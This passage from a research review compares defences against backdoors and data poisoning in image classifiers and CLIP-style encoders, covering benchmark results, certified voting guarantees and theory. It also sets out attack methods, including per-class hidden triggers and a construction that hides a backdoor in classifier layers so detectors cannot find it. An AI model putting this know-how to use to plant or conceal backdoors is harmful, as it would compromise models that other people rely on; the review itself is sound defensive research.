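An attacker with full knowledge of T-Core can also design a trigger that resembles the seed images of the target class in every layer. When the trigger changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, one poisoned image entered the seed and the attack success rate was 13.4%. At 16 out of 255, 38 poisoned images entered and the attack success rate was 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues have not tested T-Core on zero-shot models such as CLIP.

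### Breaking the circle

Meta-Sift and T-Core only partly avoid the circular problem, because both assume that most examples in each class are clean. Defenders cannot confirm this assumption from the dataset alone, so they need some information from outside it.

The most direct solution is to use data of known origin, such as photographs that the defender took or commissioned. Collecting it is realistic for DECREE's 1,000 images or for PGRL on a small set of classes, but expensive for CleanCLIP. The data should not come from whoever supplied the encoder, because a dishonest supplier could put the same trigger in both.

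Data collected before the attack can also serve as trusted data. If a dataset's publisher recorded a digital fingerprint of each image when collecting it, a developer can detect images that someone has swapped since. Several web-scale datasets have integrity checks that work this way. A matching fingerprint shows that the image has not changed, but not that it was clean when the publisher downloaded it.

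If poison is rare, a small random sample will probably be clean anyway. With a poisoning rate r, the chance that n random examples contain no poison is (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Poisoning rate | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

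If 0.01% of the training pairs are poisoned, which is enough to attack CLIP, a developer could draw 1,000 pairs at random and have a 90% chance that all of them are clean. At the 5% or 10% poisoning rates common in experiments on classifiers, a random sample of that size would almost certainly contain poisoned examples.

It also fails for CleanCLIP at any of these rates. At 0.01%, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about ten poisoned ones, and Verma and colleagues found that five were enough to make the repair much less effective. The developer could filter the sample first. If SLOF caught 95% of the poison, as it did for the patch attack on a ResNet-50, an average of 0.5 poisoned pairs would remain, and the chance of a clean sample would be about 60%.

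## Which defences hold up when tested side by side?

Researchers who design a defence usually also choose the attacks, datasets and settings for testing it, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defences and found that 73% of the papers relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet. About 58% considered an adaptive attack (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

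They then compared a selection of the defences under common conditions, and most of those that worked on small images failed on ImageNet.

### How the comparison worked

The selection included 15 defences by one count in the paper and 16 by another. Abad and colleagues tested them on MNIST, on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and on ImageNet, with four image classifiers. Three of these were convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one was a transformer (ViT-B/16). There were five attacks:

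- a patch
- a blended picture
- a slight warp
- AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial pattern that works across many images
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack

The attacker poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and some runs had no poison. Each defence used the default settings in its published code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

AdvDoor and Narcissus had attack success rates below 6% on MNIST and ImageNet even without a defence, so the useful ImageNet results cover only three attacks.

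### Most defences kept either the accuracy or the backdoor out

The table shows average results with 1% of the data poisoned, listing ASR first and clean accuracy second. The "no attack" columns give the accuracy when the developer applies the defence to unpoisoned data. The no-defence row averages over all four poisoning rates, so small differences from it mean little.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, no attack | ImageNet | ImageNet, no attack |
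|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% / 75% | 79.9% | 74% / 71% | 69.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | Filters training images | 63.5% / 57.9% | 69.1% | 84.6% / 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | Filters training images | 65.7% / 68.5% | 69.2% | No result | No result |
| Meta-Sift | Selects clean training images | 22.7% / 12.3% | 12.6% | 0.2% / 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Scale-Up | Rejects suspicious inputs | 62.4% / 63.2% | 62.4% | 84.7% / 19.6% | 20.2% |
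| BadExpert | Rejects suspicious inputs | 73.9% / 82.1% | 82.4% | 57.3% / 76.8% | 78.7% |
| CBD | Robust training | 46.0% / 59.9% | 44.1% | 27.8% / 32.7% | 31.2% |
| PDB | Robust training | 36.7% / 64.8% | 71.6% | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | Robust training | 18.1% / 55.2% | 55.3% | 2.9% / 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Repair | 33.2% / 64.5% | 68.3% | 50.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% |
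| I-BAU | Repair | 24.6% / 40.2% | 39.6% | 0.9% / 2.1% | 1.2% |
| AIBD | Repair | 0.1% / 2.9% | 3.6% | No result | No result |

The averages include only runs that finished, which probably explains why BadExpert's accuracy is higher than that of undefended models.

Most filters kept a fair amount of accuracy on CIFAR-100 but left the backdoor active. Spectral Signatures and Scale-Up left the attack success rate (ASR) above 60%, because the poisoned images or triggered inputs they missed were enough for the attack to work. On ImageNet, both also lost most of their accuracy. Incompatibility Clustering failed even against the simple patch, with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

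Several other methods lowered the ASR by ruining the classifier. AIBD had an ASR of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was only 2.9%, and a classifier that can no longer recognise ordinary images is unlikely to recognise the trigger.

A ruined classifier can also have a high ASR. After Neural Attention Distillation, the ImageNet classifiers had an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and an ASR of 50% even without an attack. Each classifier probably gave the same answer for every image, which would make its ASR 100% if that answer was the target class and 0% otherwise. ABL shows the same pattern. Its ImageNet accuracy was 69.7% with no poison, but 0.1% with both 1% poison (ASR 0%) and 20% poison (ASR 100%).

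PDB and Neural Attention Distillation gave the best balance between ASR and accuracy on CIFAR-100. They reduced the ASR of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, with an accuracy of 60 to 70%, but did much worse against Narcissus. Trap and Replace did better against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of 53%, but its results depended heavily on the classifier, with an average ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on the transformer.

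### Why Meta-Sift did well on ImageNet

Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. It kept the attack success rate at or below 1% on every classifier, with accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was only about 12%, which is plausible for a classifier trained on the small clean subset that Meta-Sift is designed to find.

The ImageNet result is harder to explain. Meta-Sift assumes that poison is a minority in every class. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, and poisoning 1% of the whole dataset means about 12,000 poisoned images. If they all carry the target label, they outnumber the real images in that class by about nine to one. On CIFAR-100, where the same problem arises with fewer poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) against Meta-Sift rose from 8.3% with 0.5% poison to 68.3% with 20%.

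One possible explanation is that the ImageNet classifiers started from weights already trained on clean data. A small subset could then be enough to keep accuracy high but too little to plant a backdoor. If so, the result would depend largely on the clean starting weights, and a developer who trains from scratch should not expect the same.

### Cost, running time and repeatability

Some defences reduce accuracy even when the data has not been poisoned. On clean CIFAR-100 data, PDB lowered it by about eight percentage points and Trap and Replace by about 25. A developer who does not know whether the data is poisoned has to accept this loss to use either defence as a precaution.

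Incompatibility Clustering, PDB and AIBD have no ImageNet results because they did not finish within ten hours. Other runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. Only about 5% of the reviewed papers report running time, so developers usually cannot tell in advance whether a defence is practical for a large dataset.

Results also varied between identical runs. Abad and colleagues repeated the patch attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

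### The separate test of model detectors

Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, only decide whether a classifier has a backdoor, so Abad and colleagues tested them separately on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful patch and AdvDoor attacks on different classifiers but missed successful Narcissus attacks. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other classifiers.

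This test used only MNIST and CIFAR-100, and Unicorn could not process MNIST's greyscale images without changes. All ten models were poisoned, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments tested only about 15 of the 183 defences, and only on images. Abad and colleagues used default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they would with tuning. Default settings are still a reasonable test, because a real developer does not know the attacker's trigger and so cannot tune a defence against it.

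The comparison tested only classifiers, which is its main gap for someone with an image-text encoder. It includes none of the methods designed for encoders, such as SafeCLIP, DECREE or CleanCLIP, so it can't be used to rank them. It does give good reason to distrust results from small datasets.

### An attack that got past both removal and detection

New attacks can also make older results obsolete. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own nearly invisible trigger, so the attacker can make the classifier choose any class by changing the trigger.

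Doing this separately for every class would normally take a lot of poison. The attacker reduces the amount by using a graph neural network, which links similar classes and designs their triggers together. Poisoned images for one class then also make the triggers for similar classes more effective. With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the data, the average ASR was 72.0%, compared with 0.4% for an earlier attack of this type using the same amount. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The attack worked less well on a transformer, where two images per class gave an ASR of 5.1% and eight gave 75.4%.

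Lin and colleagues tested fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation as ways to remove backdoors, using 1% of ImageNet as clean data and allowing accuracy to fall by at most two points. The methods lowered the attack success rate by only 3.6 to 7.8 points. With eight poisoned images per class, the rate stayed above 84%.

Five detectors also did badly:

- STRIP and Scale-Up, which check inputs, had an AUC below 0.5 at every poisoning rate, which is worse than guessing.
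- IBD-PSC, another input detector, reached 0.75 with five poisoned images per class but only 0.27 with two.
- BARBIE and MM-BD, which check models, judged every backdoored classifier to be clean.

MM-BD probably failed for the same reason that Neural Cleanse fails with many targets: no class stands out from the others.

### Are hidden backdoors easier to remove?

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that attackers who can only poison data face a trade-off between avoiding detection and surviving repair. Poisoning more images makes the classifier learn the backdoor more firmly, which makes it harder to remove but easier to detect. An attacker can poison fewer images to avoid detection, but a routine repair is then more likely to remove the backdoor.

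To test this, they developed a repair and a detector. The repair fine-tunes the classifier on a small set of trusted, labelled images with the loss

L = L(classification) + λ₁·L(similarity) + λ₂·‖W(new) − W(old)‖

The similarity term is high if the differences between classes point in the same directions in the new model's internal representations as in the old model's, or if the new model represents different classes similarly. Lowering this term rearranges the representations, much as PAR does for CLIP. The classification term keeps ordinary images correctly labelled, and the last term keeps the weights close to their old values.

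The detector uses the repaired model to improve trigger inversion. Ordinary trigger inversion often finds a pattern that would also fool a clean classifier, such as a faint aeroplane that causes any image to be classified as an aeroplane. Lukas and Kerschbaum instead search for a pattern that makes the suspect model predict the target class while the repaired model still classifies the image correctly. A natural weakness usually affects both models, so a pattern that affects only the suspect model is more likely to come from an attacker.

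On CIFAR-10, five patched images gave an ASR of 69%, and the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56. Twenty images raised the ASR to 99% and the AUC to 0.80. Although backdoors planted with fewer images were harder to detect, removing them did less harm to accuracy, which fell by about one percentage point for a backdoor planted with ten images and nearly two points for one planted with 2,000.

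The next table shows results for six attacks on ImageNet. The last two columns give the ASR after repair using trusted data equal to 1% and 2.5% of the training set, with accuracy falling by at most two points.

| Attack | ASR before repair | Detection AUC | ASR, 1% trusted data | ASR, 2.5% trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| Patch with cover samples | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |
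| Blended picture with cover samples | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
| Adversarial pattern, clean-label | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| Reflection, clean-label | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
| Slight warp | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 1% |

No attack in the table was both hard to detect and hard to remove. The three attacks that best survived repair with 1% trusted data were all easy to detect. The two that were hard to detect were easy to remove. The reflection attack was easy to detect and easy to remove, so an attack that is easy to detect is not always hard to remove. The evidence is limited because each repair figure comes from a single run. Also, 2.5% of ImageNet is about 31,000 labelled images.

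These experiments also show that tuning does not solve every problem in Abad and colleagues' comparison. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned each repair by planting a known patch backdoor in a model of their own and choosing the settings that removed it best. Neural Attention Distillation no longer ruined the ImageNet classifier, because they stopped it once accuracy had fallen by two points. But with 2.5% trusted data, the patch still worked on 71% of images. After Fine-Pruning, it worked on 93%.

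Two of the three removal methods that failed against IU also fail against an ordinary patch on ImageNet, which weakens the conclusions one can draw from IU. Lin and colleagues did not try the stronger repair or the detector from *Pick your Poison*, so it is unclear whether IU escapes the trade-off.

### Attackers who control the weights

The argument depends on the attacker controlling only the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed an attack for someone who controls training and can place the backdoor in a small, random subset of the weights. This attack survived repair with an ASR of at least 75% and was also hard to detect, with the detector's AUC at most 0.66.

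Their other adaptive attack used only poisoned data. It split a large trigger into several pieces, put one piece on each training image and used several at once during the attack. The ASR after repair was at least 35%, but the attack was easy to detect, as expected from the trade-off.

Attackers who control the weights are more relevant to people who download encoders. The BadVision attack, for example, evaded detection by DECREE and survived mild fine-tuning.

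Lukas and Kerschbaum also fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on poisoned data. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, they could not remove most of the backdoors without losing more than two points of accuracy, and fully repairing the model lowered accuracy by up to eight points. Their detector still reliably identified the poisoned models. Of the two defences, detection therefore seems more dependable for CLIP, which is consistent with the accuracy losses that Verma and colleagues found with CleanCLIP.

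### Does it help to combine defences?

If the trade-off holds, detection and repair work better together than their separate results suggest. Suppose 100 models have backdoors, a detector misses 20 of them, and a repair fails on 20. The number of backdoors that survive both depends on how the failures overlap:

| Overlap between the failures | Backdoors that survive both |
|---|---|
| The detector misses only backdoors that the repair removes | 0 |
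| The failures are independent | 4 |
| Both fail on the same models | 20 |

*Pick your Poison* suggests that poisoned data leads to something close to the first row, while an attacker who controls the weights can aim for the last row. To benefit, the user has to repair every model that passes the detector, including clean ones, and accept the loss of accuracy each time.

There is little direct evidence on how well defences work in combination. Fewer than 5% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review combine methods from different stages, and the review's experiments tested each defence on its own. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) describes detection as complementary to repair, but this is a classification of methods, not a test of both together.

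Some combinations of defences have given encouraging results. Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector counts as a combination because it needs a repaired model, and it beat Neural Cleanse at every amount of poison they tried. For CLIP, Huang and colleagues got the lowest attack success rates by filtering the data and then training with added losses. Abbasi and colleagues describe a version of ABL that adds adversarial training and produces models that resist both backdoors and adversarial examples.

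Milakovic (2021) found in *Backdoor defenses* that combining defences sometimes, but not always, improved on the individual methods. The thesis examined older defences for image classifiers, including activation clustering and Fine-Pruning, and the results depended strongly on the dataset, model and settings.

Defences can work against each other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, studied combinations that protect models against different risks, such as adversarial examples, privacy leaks and theft. In their account, conflicts arise when a later defence undoes the changes made by an earlier one or blocks something the earlier one relies on. For example, adversarial training can weaken the harmless backdoor that some owners plant as a watermark to prove that a model is theirs.

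Checking for the two causes of conflict gave a balanced accuracy of 86% in predicting which of 30 previously untested combinations of defences would work. A common rule of thumb is to choose defences that act at different stages, such as one before training and one after. Its balanced accuracy on the same combinations was only 36%, where guessing would give 50%.

The same conflict could easily arise when developers combine backdoor detection with removal, which Duddu and colleagues did not test. PDB protects a classifier by planting a second backdoor, which the developer controls and uses to override the attacker's. A developer who later applies a general backdoor repair might remove the protective backdoor and leave the attacker's in place. Running a detector before the repair avoids this kind of conflict because the detector does not change the weights, but the detector might flag the protective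 backdoor as an attack.

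## What can be proved about each defence?

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from experiments, which cover only the attacks that researchers thought to try, whereas a proof covers every attack that meets its conditions. Theorists have proved results about robust training, filtering, model detection and repair, but real encoders rarely meet the conditions of these proofs.

### Training by voting

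*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a form of robust training with a guarantee. The developer splits the training set into k separate parts, called shards, trains one classifier on each, and uses the classifiers' most common answer. Each example belongs to only one shard, so a poisoned example can change at most one classifier's vote.

Suppose there are 1,000 shards, and a photograph of a dog gets 620 votes for "dog", 300 for "banana" and 80 for other classes. At worst, each poisoned example turns one "dog" vote into a "banana" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 159 inserted examples, "dog" still leads by 461 to 459. After 160 the classes are level, and the answer depends on the rule for ties. In general,

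guaranteed number of insertions = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − b) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading class and its closest rival, b is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, this gives 159 or 160.

Altering an existing photograph counts as a removal plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different shard. If the rival wins ties, the guarantee in the example covers only 79 altered photographs.

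The guarantee holds only if a poisoned example cannot influence other shards. Levine and Feizi assign each image by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k, so the shard depends on that image alone. If they assigned images in order, inserting one image could move every later image to a different shard. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the images and fix the random seeds.

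The developer does not need trusted data. Even when the voting classifiers were trained on poisoned data, the formula gives the number of poisoned examples that could have been present without changing the answer. This also works for images with a trigger. If a patched dog gets 620 votes for "dog" and 300 for "banana", up to 159 inserted examples could not have changed the result. However, Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee does not help if the patch would also fool classifiers trained on clean data.

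### The cost in accuracy and computing

With k shards, no guarantee can cover more than k/2 insertions, so strong protection requires many shards, which leaves each classifier with little training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images are still certain to get the correct label.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for half the images |
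|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting works well on handwritten digits, which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, voting with 50 shards guarantees correct predictions on half of the images despite nine insertions, or 0.018% of the data, but accuracy is only about 70%. With 1,000 shards, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images, so no guarantee of correct predictions can cover half of them.

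Wang and Feizi tested the method on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They also narrowed the networks as the number of shards rose, dividing each layer's width by √k, because a network that learns from less data can be smaller.

| Shards | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 0 insertions |
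| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 1 insertion |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 8 insertions |

Training therefore need not take longer, but classifying an image requires running it through all the networks. The loss of accuracy is the bigger problem, though accuracy falls less on easier tasks. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 shards.

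Voting can also weaken attacks that are too large for the guarantee to cover. With 32 patched images in the ImageNet data, the ASR was 70.3% for a single network and 22.5% for 16 shards. Each shard contained about two poisoned images, often too few for a network to learn the trigger. With 384 poisoned images, or about 24 per shard, the ASR was 97.3%, almost the same as without the defence. A one-pixel trigger is harder to learn, so voting still lowered the ASR from 67.4% to 0.35% with 1,281 poisoned images.

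### Stronger guarantees from the same votes

Later methods try to get more protection from each shard. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses each example in several classifiers. Further gains of this kind may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as little data as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from classifiers that need fewer examples.

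Levine and Feizi had already shown how much a shared encoder can help when an attacker can change only the labels. The images are then trustworthy, so the developer can train one encoder on all of them without labels and use the shards only to train small classifiers on its embeddings. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 shards gave 89.0% accuracy and protected half of the images against 392 changed labels. A developer with a trusted encoder could probably use voting in a similar way to protect a downstream classifier from poisoned data. Voting would not protect against a backdoor in the encoder, because all the classifiers would share it.

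The basic guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each classifier can withstand. Suppose ten classifiers vote seven to three, ties go to the answer with three votes, and changing any one vote takes at least 40 changed labels. The basic formula guarantees the answer against only one changed label. But the attacker has to change two votes, which takes at least 80 labels, so the answer is safe against 79.

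On CIFAR-10, ten shards with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 shards with the basic formula. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks and does not cover poisoned images.

Other kinds of model have the same trade-off. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the accuracy of voting on graph data by 15 to 20%. On the smaller datasets, however, voting with few shards still gave almost no useful guarantee against even one poisoned label or connection.

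Voting can also protect generated text, with each model voting on the next token (a word or part of a word). However, one changed token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between guaranteeing that the text stays exactly the same and guaranteeing that a particular harmful output will not appear. It gives the second guarantee for an agent's tool calls with up to 0.5% of the dataset modified. Running many models for each answer is still slow.

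### Why voting does not yet work for CLIP

An encoder produces an embedding rather than a class, so there are no votes to count. Averaging the embeddings would not work either, because separately trained encoders map the same picture to different points. A developer could instead train many copies of CLIP and combine their zero-shot classifications by vote.

A short calculation shows how little data each copy could have. Suppose the attacker inserts a share r of a dataset with n pairs. A guarantee against all rn insertions takes at least 2rn shards, so the average shard holds at most

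n / (2rn) = 1 / (2r) pairs.

At r = 0.01%, a rate at which attacks on CLIP already work, the limit is 5,000 pairs per shard, however large the full dataset is. Models trained on a million pairs in the RoCLIP experiments had a zero-shot accuracy of only 9.6% on ImageNet, so 5,000 pairs would be far too few. The limit would be less severe if attackers needed a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed share, as in some attacks on language models, because the shards could then grow with the dataset.

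### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, a method for deleting poisoned examples gives a method for training a model to resist them, and vice versa.

Manoj and Blum start from the idea that a classifier can learn a backdoor only if it has room for extra rules that do not affect ordinary data. Suppose each image consists of three numbers, and the third is always 0 in ordinary images. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so its third weight has no effect on ordinary images. An attacker can choose a trigger that sets the third number to 1, and training will then find a weight that makes the trigger determine the answer. Manoj and Blum call this room "memorisation capacity". If it is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, no backdoor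 attack of the kind they study can succeed.

To define resistance to backdoors, they use a stricter measure of error than ordinary accuracy. For a classifier h and a set S of examples x with labels y,

R(h, S) = average over S of [1 if h(p(x)) ≠ y for some allowed trigger p, otherwise 0]

The allowed triggers include leaving the image unchanged. A classifier therefore gets a dog photograph right only if it predicts "dog" without a trigger and with every trigger on the list. The two tasks are then:

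- **Backdoor filtering:** given a partly poisoned dataset S, find a subset S′ such that the classifier with the lowest R on S′ also has a low R on new data.
- **Robust generalisation:** given the same dataset, produce a classifier with a low R on new data by any method.

A good filter leads to a robust classifier. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 300 are poisoned. The filter keeps at least 99% of the 700 clean examples, so it discards at most seven of them. Some classifier has an R of at most 1% on everything the filter kept, and the developer trains until they find such a classifier. It makes at most ten errors on the kept examples. Even if it is also wrong about all seven discarded clean examples, it fails on at most 17 of the 700 clean examples, or 2.4%. With enough clean examples, its error on new data will be similar.

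Robust training can also be used to detect poisoned examples. The developer randomly splits the dataset into two halves, trains a robust classifier on each, and uses each classifier to check the other half. The developer deletes an example if any allowed trigger makes the classifier's prediction differ from the label. For instance, a robust classifier recognises a dog in an image with a trigger patch, so the developer deletes that image if it is labelled "banana". Almost all clean examples pass. Training must tolerate a higher share of poison than the full dataset contains, because one half may hold up to twice that share.

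Manoj and Blum's theorems require the following:

- There are two classes of roughly similar size, and some classifier of the chosen type labels everything correctly.
- The developer knows which triggers are possible, and none of them changes an image's true label.
- The developer can find the classifier with the lowest R on a given dataset. For the methods to be practical as well as possible in principle, this search must be efficient.
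- There are enough clean examples for the complexity of the classifiers, and that complexity is finite in a technical sense (the VC dimension of the robust loss).
- At most a third of the data is poisoned when going from filtering to robust training. In the other direction the limit is a sixth, and the robust training method must tolerate twice the actual share.

The same measure can show that a dataset contains poison. If the classifier has to ignore the patch, a patched dog labelled "banana" contradicts an unpatched dog labelled "dog". If every classifier has a high R on the dataset, some labels must be wrong. In Manoj and Blum's experiments on handwritten digits, R on the training data rose with the share of poison.

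This equivalence applies to filtering training data, not to testing a finished model, because someone who downloads an encoder has no training examples to filter. Even a perfect robust training method would not help this user find out whether the encoder has a backdoor.

The theorem also does not directly apply to the practical filters for CLIP. It assumes that, after filtering, the developer trains against every allowed trigger, which limits the harm from a few missed examples. Ordinary retraining lacks this protection. For a large neural network, nobody can list all possible triggers or be sure of finding the classifier with the lowest R. Contrastive training has no class labels, so the theorem would need a new definition of error before it could apply to an encoder.

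### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. "Undetectable" means no test with a realistic running time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing.

One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers will almost never find a valid signature by chance, though the backdoor may be visible in the model's code. A second kind stays hidden even from a tester who can read every weight. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind works only for networks with a single layer of random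 weights, which are very different from the networks people download.

Choudhary and colleagues extend the second idea to ordinary trained image classifiers. They treat a classifier as an encoder followed by one or more fully connected layers, which turn the embedding into a class. The attacker leaves the encoder alone and changes some of the weights in those later layers. If w is the list of weights leading into one neuron, the two versions to compare are

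clean reference: w + η

backdoored: w + η + ξ·s

Here η is random noise on every weight, ξ is a random number for each neuron, and s is a secret direction that involves only a few of the weights. The attacker designs a faint trigger that moves the encoder's output along s. Neurons with a positive ξ then respond more strongly, and similar changes in later layers carry this signal to the target class. Ordinary images have almost no component along s, so the added term barely affects them.

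Although the noise hides the backdoor, a tester who knew the direction s would find that the weights vary slightly too much along it. A tester who doesn't know s has to solve a problem called Sparse PCA, which is to decide whether random data has extra variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. For a layer with 512 inputs, the attack uses 22 of them, and there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 inputs. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve Sparse PCA if the extra variance is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that an efficient test for their backdoor would yield such an algorithm.

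Even a user who compares the download with the original weights w from the official release can tell only that the weights have changed, not whether the change is harmless noise or noise with a backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.6% on a vision transformer and 93.5% on a ResNet-18. On traffic signs, it was lower, at 61 to 75%, and varied greatly between runs. Over nine combinations of network and dataset, three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, flagged backdoored and clean models at rates that differed by only 0.12 on average. For a perfect detector, the difference would be 1.

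The guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable becomes exact only as the layers grow without limit, so it is weaker for the tested networks, which have a fixed size. The backdoored ResNet-18 models averaged 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.8% for the clean reference models. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect could have spotted many of them without looking at the weights. The transformer lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, so this check would not have worked on it.

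The proof also largely does not apply to encoders, because the backdoor is in the layers after the encoder. A user who keeps only the encoder and trains a new classifier on it removes the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues mention another construction for arbitrary neural networks, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. These results are therefore good reason to doubt that a perfect test for encoders exists, but they do not show that attackers can already evade every practical test.

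These results concern tests run on the model before anyone has seen a triggered input. They do not rule out catching the trigger when the attacker uses it.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that no test can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data. This limit does not depend on cryptography or on how long the test runs.

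Bananas often carry a brand sticker. Suppose 5% of the banana photographs in a dataset show a small blue sticker, and a classifier learns to label anything with that sticker "banana". The photographs might come from a shop that sells this brand, or from an attacker who added the sticker as a trigger. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only the dataset must return the same result in both.

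The accidental birthday-cake backdoor is a real example, because the data alone could not show whether anyone had planted it.

Every detector must therefore assume some difference between backdoors and ordinary features, such as a small trigger. A developer who only wants a safe model may not need to know whether a backdoor was planted, since an attacker can exploit an accidental one too. But a detector that flags every strong feature would also remove useful ones, such as the stripes that help a classifier recognise zebras.

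### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor can sometimes still be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for computing the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs, without trying to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add x and y more reliably, the user picks a random number u and computes

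C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

Suppose n is 100 and P gives the wrong answer to 37 + 85, which should be 22 modulo 100. With u = 50, the user asks P for 37 + 50 = 87 and 85 − 50 = 35, and then for 87 + 35 = 122, which is 22 modulo 100. The u cancels out, so the user gets the right answer without asking P for 37 + 85.

All three answers are correct with a probability of about 0.85³, or 61%. Since this is more than half, the user can repeat the calculation with different values of u and take the most common result, which is very likely to be right.

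A backdoor is harder to avoid than random errors. An attacker could corrupt every sum that begins with 37. These are only 1% of all sums, but corrupting them would spoil the first step for every u. The methods for machine-learning models therefore choose their questions so that each one, taken alone, is a completely random input. If the model is accurate on most inputs, each answer is probably good, whichever input the attacker has targeted.

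Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, averages the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input. This is not enough to stop a backdoor, because the attacker who plants it can also corrupt the model's answers to all the nearby inputs.

### The result for nearly linear functions

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a method works when the true labels are numbers that depend almost linearly on the input. To find the label of a possibly backdoored input x\*, the user proceeds as follows:

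1. The program draws two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x\*. It chooses their distances so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all allowed inputs.
2. It asks the suspect model for the labels of these two inputs, but not for that of x\*.
3. It draws a straight line through the two answers and reads off the value at x\*.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers have little effect.

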